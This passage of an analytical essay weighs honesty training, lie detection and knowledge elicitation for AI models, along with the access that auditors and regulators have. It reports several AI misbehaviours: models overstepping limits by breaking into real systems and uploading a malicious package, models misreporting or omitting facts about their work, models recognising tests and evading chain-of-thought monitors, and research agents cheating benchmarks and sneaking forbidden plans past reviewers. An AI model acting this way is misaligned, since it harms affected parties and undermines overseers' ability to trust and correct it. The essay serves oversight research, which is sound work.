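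Fitting a probe to labelled examples and scoring statements with it both require the model's activations, but not its weights. A developer could run an auditor's text through the model and send back the activations from a few layers. The developer could also run the auditor's finished probe, which is typically a few thousand numbers, and return only the scores. Steering a model, or calculating how its activations affect its later words, requires deeper access because the auditor has to intervene in the network or trace calculations through it.

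*Frontier AI Auditing* puts training data, source code and internal records in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a person can have a model's weights without them. Access to training data allowed the search that helped uncover the hidden goal in Anthropic's auditing exercise. An auditor also needs training records to check that a developer kept a detector out of training.

The usual labels for levels of access can mislead because papers define them differently. In *Expanding External Access*, "grey-box" covers token probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the logs and prompts but none of the internals. An auditor who is offered "grey-box access" therefore has to ask whether she can run a probe.

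| Method | Access it needs | Developer | External auditor | Regulator | User of an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty training of the deployed model | Control of the weights in use | Yes | No | No | Only for her own copy |
| Questioning an honest copy | Fine-tuning | Yes | If the developer allows it | With cooperation or legal powers | Yes |
| Prompted questioning and judges | Queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
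| Measuring how the model leans | Token probabilities | Yes | If the interface shows them | If the interface shows them | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Full reasoning text | Yes | If the developer allows it | With cooperation or legal powers | Yes, if the model writes its reasoning |
| Probes and activation oracles | Activations | Yes | If the developer allows it | With cooperation or legal powers | Yes |
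| Searching the training data | Training data | Yes | If the developer allows it | With cooperation or legal powers | Only if the developer released it |

### Changing the product or only a copy

Only a developer can improve the honesty of the model its customers use. A user of an open-weight model can train their own copy to be more honest, as Casademunt and colleagues did with a censored model, but this doesn't change anyone else's copy. If an auditor trains a copy to be honest and it reveals a hidden goal, the auditor has learned something important about the product but hasn't changed it.

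Honesty training therefore depends on what the developer wants. Customers notice when a coding agent falsely claims to have finished its work, so a developer has a commercial reason to stop it. The reason is weaker for lies that customers never discover. Honesty training can also weaken behavior that customers value, such as GPT-4.1's obedience to the system prompt in Li and colleagues' experiment.

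### Whether the auditor is questioning the right model

Prompted questioning needs the least access, but its results apply only to the system that answered. An interface may add a hidden system prompt, block some replies or pass difficult requests to a different model. The developer may have updated the model since the audit. Developers may do all of this in good faith, but one that wanted to deceive an auditor could give her account a better-behaved model.

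An auditor can partly check whether her audit account reaches the same system that customers use by opening an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't connect with her. Suppose she asks the same question 200 times on each account, and the model confesses in 4% of its answers on the audit account and 10% on the customer account. The difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rates match, she has some evidence that the system is the same.

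This check is impossible for a model that a company uses only internally, because there is no customer account to compare. Such models may need checking the most. OpenAI's outside assessments, which began in November 2026, focus on models during training and internal use.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

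A METR team began work at Anthropic in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

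METR's ability to run probes presumably depends on whether those risk assessment teams can. The ban on seeing the architecture need not prevent this, since a researcher can fit a probe to lists of activations without knowing how the network is arranged. The ban would be more of a problem for tools that intervene in the network.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

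OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce (a lab that studies AI behaviour). Only Goodfire's announced task is to analyse model internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks much like contract work. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples from the relevant checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and records from the monitoring systems.

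Six Apollo researchers will have four months at OpenAI to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. They can query checkpoints and read relevant code, training data, rewards and available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access is enough to use a chain-of-thought judge, and the reward records might show whether a detector had influenced training. But OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

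OpenAI's assessors can see far less than its employees can. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

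### What laws and the White House accord add

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined. The wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though it doesn't mention them. These powers are for investigating particular models, so they don't give researchers or auditors a standing right of access.

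Illinois has the first US state law that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. These developers must commission an audit every year from January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

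An Illinois auditor's access to activations will probably depend on what the developer has promised to do. If the developer's published safety framework relies on a lie detector, the auditor has grounds to ask for the detector's test results and perhaps to run it. If the framework never mentions one, the auditor may have no grounds to look inside the model. This gives developers a reason to keep their published commitments vague.

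As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register can help developers or regulators find an auditor and lets people report misconduct, but it doesn't give auditors access to model internals.

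The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Each company agrees to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The accord could cover a lie detector that a company uses for monitoring, but the company and its chosen evaluator would decide what the evaluator may see.

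### Using a detector's results from outside

A regulator without access to activations can still use a developer's results if someone can check them. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of check a confirmatory assessment. The assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, without applying her own methods.

METR has already done this for other safety claims. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Such reviews can be unfavorable to the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

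To allow the same kind of review for a lie detector, a developer would have to disclose, among other things, the detector's error rates for the current version of the model, at the threshold the developer uses, with separate figures for each type of lie. An AUROC is not enough, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. The false positive rate should be measured in ordinary use.

The developer should also describe how it produced the lies in its test data, how it established what the model believed, and how many examples it discarded. A detector can look much better than it is if researchers discard the cases where they cannot prove what the model believed. A regulator should ask whether the lies and the honest statements followed the same kind of prompt, because some probes got high scores by recognising the prompt.

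Finally, the developer should state every way the detector influenced training. This includes using it to set rewards and penalties, choose which answers labellers checked, drop flagged answers, and discard models that failed. The regulator needs to know how many models failed before one passed.

An auditor can then use a sample to check the developer's claim about the detector's accuracy. Suppose the developer claims that it wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. The auditor runs the detector on 300 ordinary responses chosen at random. Because lies are rare, the share it flags should be close to the false positive rate, so she doesn't need to know which responses are honest. She decides beforehand to reject the claim if the detector flags eight or more. She would then reject the claim about 1% of the time if it were true, and about 98% of the time if the real rate were 5%.

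Random samples don't work for estimating the true positive rate. In the earlier example of a million responses containing 1,000 lies, a detector that catches 95% of them leaves 50 lies among roughly 989,000 unflagged responses. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses would have a 95% chance of containing no lies. Even if the detector caught only half of all lies, that chance would be 60%.

The auditor therefore needs her own set of lies that the developer has never seen. She might give a coding agent tasks where she can check its report against the log, and collect 60 false reports. If the developer claims to catch 95% of lies, the detector should miss about three. She could reject the claim if it misses seven or more. She would then reject a true claim about 3% of the time, and if the detector catches only 80% of lies, she would reject the claim about 97% of the time. This tests only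 one type of lie, so she would need a new collection for each other type.

None of these checks requires her to have direct access to activations, because the developer can run the detector for her. But she then has to trust that the developer ran the same detector on the same model. The developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of both beforehand, which would change if anyone altered the files, and let her watch the test.

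She should also try to beat the detector, because error rates on fixed examples may be a poor guide to how well it works on a model that has learned to evade it. As a partial precedent, METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Funding research and funding access

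A funder outside the AI companies can pay for a better honesty-training recipe, but only a developer can apply it to its own model. The money is most likely to matter if the recipe is cheap, doesn't make the model less useful, and is something the developer wouldn't have found anyway. Wang and colleagues' best recipe resembled what Anthropic was already doing, which suggests the last condition may be hard to meet.

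Outsiders can use better prompted questions immediately. People who run open-weight models can also use better probes immediately, but an outside auditor of a closed model can use them only if she gets access to its activations. If she has only a 20% chance of getting access, a probe is the better investment for her only if, once she has access, it would be more than five times as useful as a new set of questions. Work that raises the chance to 40% is worth as much to her as doubling the probe's usefulness.

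That work means negotiating contracts that let auditors publish unwelcome findings and building systems that return activations or probe scores without leaking the weights. Auditors also need staff who can use the access, and funding to pay them that doesn't depend on the companies they examine.

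## Where the next unit of research effort should go

A developer or funder deciding where to assign one more research team has to estimate how much harm the team would prevent in each line of work. The comparison can start with honesty training, which prevents deception, and lie detection, which catches it.

### Prevention and detection

Suppose a share *p* of the coding agent's reports are deceptive, the developer's checks miss a share *m* of those, and each missed one does harm *h* on average. Then

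expected harm per report = *p* × *m* × *h*

If 10% of reports are deceptive (*p* = 0.10) and the developer misses half of those (*m* = 0.5), she misses 50 deceptive reports in a batch of 1,000. Halving either *p* or *m* reduces that to 25, so she should work on whichever takes less effort to halve.

This assumes that lowering *p* doesn't change *m*. It might, because honesty training could mainly remove lies that the developer's checks would have caught anyway.

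| Per 1,000 reports | Deceptive | Caught | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any new work | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Better detection halves *m* | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Honesty training halves *p* and removes easy and hard lies equally | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Honesty training halves *p* but removes mainly easy lies | 50 | 10 | 40 |

If training removes mainly easy lies, the share of reports that are deceptive (*p*) falls to 0.05, but the share of those that the developer misses (*m*) rises to 0.8, and harm falls by 20% instead of 50%. Training prevents 50 deceptive reports, but the developer would have caught 40 of them anyway, so the reduction in harm comes only from the 10 she would have missed.

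Honesty training may mainly reduce lies that are easy to detect, because developers write training examples about the kinds of lie they have noticed and a grader can penalise only what it recognises. But honesty training did carry over to the ciphered instructions, where an overseer without the key could not have caught the lie. An honesty rate alone is not enough to tell whether training reduced hard-to-detect lies as well or mainly the easy ones.

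### What happens after a flag

Detection has a further condition. As Hopkins and colleagues point out, it helps only if operators have some way to correct what it finds. If someone acts on a flagged deception with probability *a*, the formula becomes

expected harm per report = *p* × *h* × (1 − *a*(1 − *m*))

When *a* is 1, this reduces to *p* × *m* × *h*. Suppose instead that reviewers act on only half of the deceptive reports that the detector flags. With the original *p* and *m*, 75 of the 1,000 reports now do harm. Halving *p* lowers that number to 37.5, while halving *m* lowers it only to 62.5. If reviewers acted on every deceptive report flagged, the number would fall to 50 with the same detector. A company that ignores half of its flags should therefore fix its procedures before it pays for a better detector.

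False alarms also take effort to check. Suppose the developer can halve *m* by relaxing her detector's threshold, but this raises the false positive rate from 5% to 20%. If missing a deception is 100 times as bad as having to check a report, the change is clearly worthwhile when 10% of reports are deceptive and breaks even at about 0.6%. Below that, the burden of extra checks outweighs the benefit of catching more deception.

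Successful honesty training can make this problem worse. At the original rates, with 5% of honest reports wrongly flagged, 50 of 95 flags (53%) are correct. After training that removes mainly easy lies, only about 10 of 57 (17%) are correct. Reviewers who find that five out of six flags are false may stop reading them, which lowers *a* when the remaining lies are the hard ones.

Honesty training causes no false alarms of its own, but it has other drawbacks. For example, it made GPT-4.1 less obedient to the system prompt.

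### Honesty training and the question of who pays

The first argument for prioritizing honesty training is its results. In the same five settings, Wang and colleagues raised honesty from 27% to 65% but raised lie-detection AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.88, and they found honesty easier to make progress on.

These numbers exaggerate the contrast because the starting points differ. The honesty gain is 52% of the distance to a perfect score, and the detection gain is 33%. Fine-tuning without the honesty prompt closed 34% of the distance, about the same as detection. These comparisons are rough because the two scales measure different things. But the best detector was itself a model that had been through honesty training, so honesty research produced much of the gain in both areas, which is a strong reason to fund more of it.

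Honesty training also works when nobody is monitoring the model. A customer who runs a coding agent overnight benefits from its honesty without installing a lie detector or checking its flags.

But developers have commercial reasons to pay for much of this work anyway. If a developer would have found an improvement six months later, an outside funder who pays for it only makes it arrive six months sooner. That can be worth a lot if an important release falls within those six months, but it is worth much less than the size of the improvement suggests.

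Commercial interest does not guarantee success. OpenAI had a strong reason to want accurate reports from GPT-6.1 Astra, because it designed the model to work with little human help, but the model was less accurate about its own actions than its predecessor. Outside funding might also do more for kinds of honesty that developers have less commercial reason to want, such as refusing a paying operator's instructions to mislead users.

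### Detection as evidence about any model

A working lie detector gives evidence about a model no matter who trained it or how, so it can find cases where honesty training has failed unnoticed. Hopkins and colleagues add that a reliable detector would make it harder for a misaligned model to hide, though it would not make the model aligned.

An Anthropic investigation in 2026 illustrates this need. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic first said the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they had written in their chains of thought. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

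The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran the model from points in the middle. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analyses of the model's internals with the best available tools only "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. A trustworthy lie detector would have been very useful here.

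The same case also shows a limit of lie detection. Anthropic says the model's reasoning was biased and that it read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. If the model had convinced itself that the systems were simulated, its statements were sincere, and even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged them. A monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident because it too accepted the model's reasoning.

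Current detectors transfer poorly to kinds of lie they were not trained on. Those are the lies investigators need help with, so even a funder who favours detection should hesitate before paying for another detector of the same type. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that other safety classifiers, such as those that detect harmful content, have the same problem. If so, learning how to train classifiers that generalise would be valuable beyond lie detection.

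Better test cases may be a safer investment. Researchers could compare any lie detectors, including future ones, on a set of models whose beliefs have been independently established.

### Elicitation and the claims nobody can check

Only knowledge elicitation directly targets claims that no overseer can check, which should become more common as models take on work that people cannot follow. But no general solution is known, and honesty training may generalize to some of these claims. How the two compare therefore depends on how far honesty training generalizes.

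Let *S* be the share of all harm from deception that comes from uncheckable claims. Suppose that a given budget spent on honesty training would remove 30% of the harm from checkable claims and a share *x* of the harm from uncheckable ones. Suppose that the same budget spent on elicitation has a 10% chance of removing 80% of the harm from uncheckable claims and otherwise achieves nothing, so that it removes 8% on average. (The 10% is a guess. It happens to match the odds that the Alignment Research Center's director gives for the Center's most ambitious goals, which are not quite the same thing.) The expected reductions in total harm are

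honesty training: 30% × (1 − *S*) + *x* × *S*

elicitation: 8% × *S*

| Harm from uncheckable claims that honesty training removes (*x*) | Elicitation does better if uncheckable claims cause more than |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 79% of all harm |
| 4% | 88% of all harm |
| 8% or more | Never |

On these numbers, honesty training stays ahead even if it carries over only slightly to uncheckable claims. Putting elicitation first requires believing that honesty training achieves almost nothing on those claims, that elicitation has more than a 10% chance of success, or that someone else will fund the honesty training.

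The last of these makes a big difference. If developers would achieve 80% of the honesty gains without outside help, the funder contributes only the remaining 20%. Elicitation then does better, even with *x* at 10%, once uncheckable claims account for more than half of the harm. This assumes that nobody else would have paid for the elicitation work, which seems more accurate for theoretical research than for training recipes.

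A funder can also limit her losses by stopping early. If the Center learns within a year that its approach has failed, as its director thinks quite possible, she loses only a year's funding. But the negative result would have to be convincing enough for her to stop, and a research group has some incentive to believe it has one more promising idea.

### Research agents and the shortage of good tests

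The value of a human research team also depends on what AI agents can do instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train out ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, hallucination and deception. For deception, the agents worked on a small Gemma model that says things it knows to be false when under pressure.

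Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train on answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

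The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 human researchers were experienced but at a disadvantage, because they had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it.

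The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour to think and write, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. These figures leave out the cost of training the target models.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent to improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment-related training. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%.

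*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated system, which had already reduced sycophancy and political bias through fine-tuning. If agents keep getting better at this, a human team looking for another honesty-training method will be competing with agents that cost much less.

People need to give the agents a score that they can raise only by making the model more honest. Chen and colleagues found that improvements on just one benchmark did not generalise. They also caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating, but they needed several layers of monitoring to be sure, and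 they note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Even honest trial and error inflates the best score. For each behaviour, the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Cheaper research allows more attempts, which increases the need for tests that were not used during those attempts.

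Agents might also learn to build the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation. Agents can also work on problems that have no existing benchmark of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns the oversight of models smarter than people, and Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That problem is close to elicitation, but researchers can score attempts at it by using questions whose answers they know and hiding the answers from the weaker model. Agents would have no such score to improve on questions whose answers people don't know.

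Training methods may become plentiful, leaving trustworthy measurement as the main constraint on progress. This forecast is uncertain because the main experiments used small models and short training runs, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each attempt would take much longer.

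### Two models and the tests they faced

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

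The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it also behaved more deceptively than the earlier model and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the decline.

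In the formula, *a* was high because the company acted on a test result, at considerable cost, before it knew how to fix the problem. Measurement therefore has value beyond helping to improve training methods. The decision is weaker evidence for the value of lie detectors, since checking the log is often enough to expose a false report of an agent's actions.

Claude Mythos 5 is the opposite case, because there was no relevant test result to act on before release. Anthropic says its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as the model showed in the cybersecurity incident. Those checks had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. In a test of this kind that Anthropic has since built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer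 models about 30% of the time.

OpenAI's next release suggests that good tests also become less informative over time. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to "omit known obstacles" when they reported their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. If a model recognises tests more often, similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour. Lie detectors would not help catch the omitted obstacles either, so a tester needs her own list of what went wrong during the task.

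### What developers and institutes put first

In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment "the main lever for avoiding misalignment harm" and describes monitoring the chain of thought as an additional layer of protection, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI also concedes in the report that it would probably not catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly. If detection is that weak, a company has to rely on prevention but has no good way to tell whether prevention has worked.

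Besides prevention, OpenAI monitors the model's full activity, including its reasoning, and says that a new model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally.

Anthropic's position is similar. It is expanding its alignment training, and it found that more of this training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. But it says that identifying the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult, and that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

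Researchers who study detection tend to prioritize better tests. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the lack of suitable examples the main bottleneck. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recommend establishing what a test model believes before trusting any result from it. They are most hopeful about detectors trained on a varied collection of such models. The Alignment Research Center is trying to explain how networks compute their answers, and success would help with elicitation.

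These priorities partly reflect what each organisation can do. OpenAI can retrain its models, whereas a government institute has to judge models that others built. An outside funder who simply adopts OpenAI's order of priorities is using a ranking suited to someone who controls the weights.

### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

For a developer, the evidence favours honesty training first. It has the best results, and the developer can apply it directly. The argument that somebody else will pay for it doesn't apply, because developers are the ones expected to pay. Lie detection comes next, mainly as an independent check on the training.

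An outside funder should probably start by funding tests in which someone has established what the model believes or did. All three approaches need these tests, automated researchers need them even more, and developers have less reason to pay for tests that make their own models look bad. After that, studying why detectors fail to transfer looks more useful than building another detector. Elicitation should get a smaller share of the funding because it is a long shot. Recipes for honesty training should come last, though not because they work badly.

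Both rankings depend on assumptions that could turn out to be wrong.

| If this turns out to be true | The ranking changes as follows |
| --- | --- |
| Developers would neglect honesty training without outside money | Honesty training moves to the top for the funder as well |
| Honesty training removes mainly lies that existing checks catch | Detection moves ahead of it, even for the developer |
| Companies ignore most correct flags | Detection falls until the companies improve their procedures |
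| Detectors begin to work on kinds of lie they were not trained on | Detection rises, and the case for auditors' access to activations becomes stronger |
| Honesty training has almost no effect on uncheckable claims, and these come to cause most of the harm | Elicitation moves to the top |
| Research agents learn to build reliable tests | Tests become cheap, and the funder should move to problems that still have no score, such as elicitation |

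Some of these questions will take years to settle, but it is much easier to find out whether honesty training removes mainly easy lies. A developer could give the coding agent 1,000 tasks where she can identify every false report from the log, both before and after a round of honesty training, and count how many false reports her existing checks miss each time. If the count falls from 50 to 25, another round of training is a good use of the team's time. If it falls only to 40, the team should work on detecting the lies that remain.
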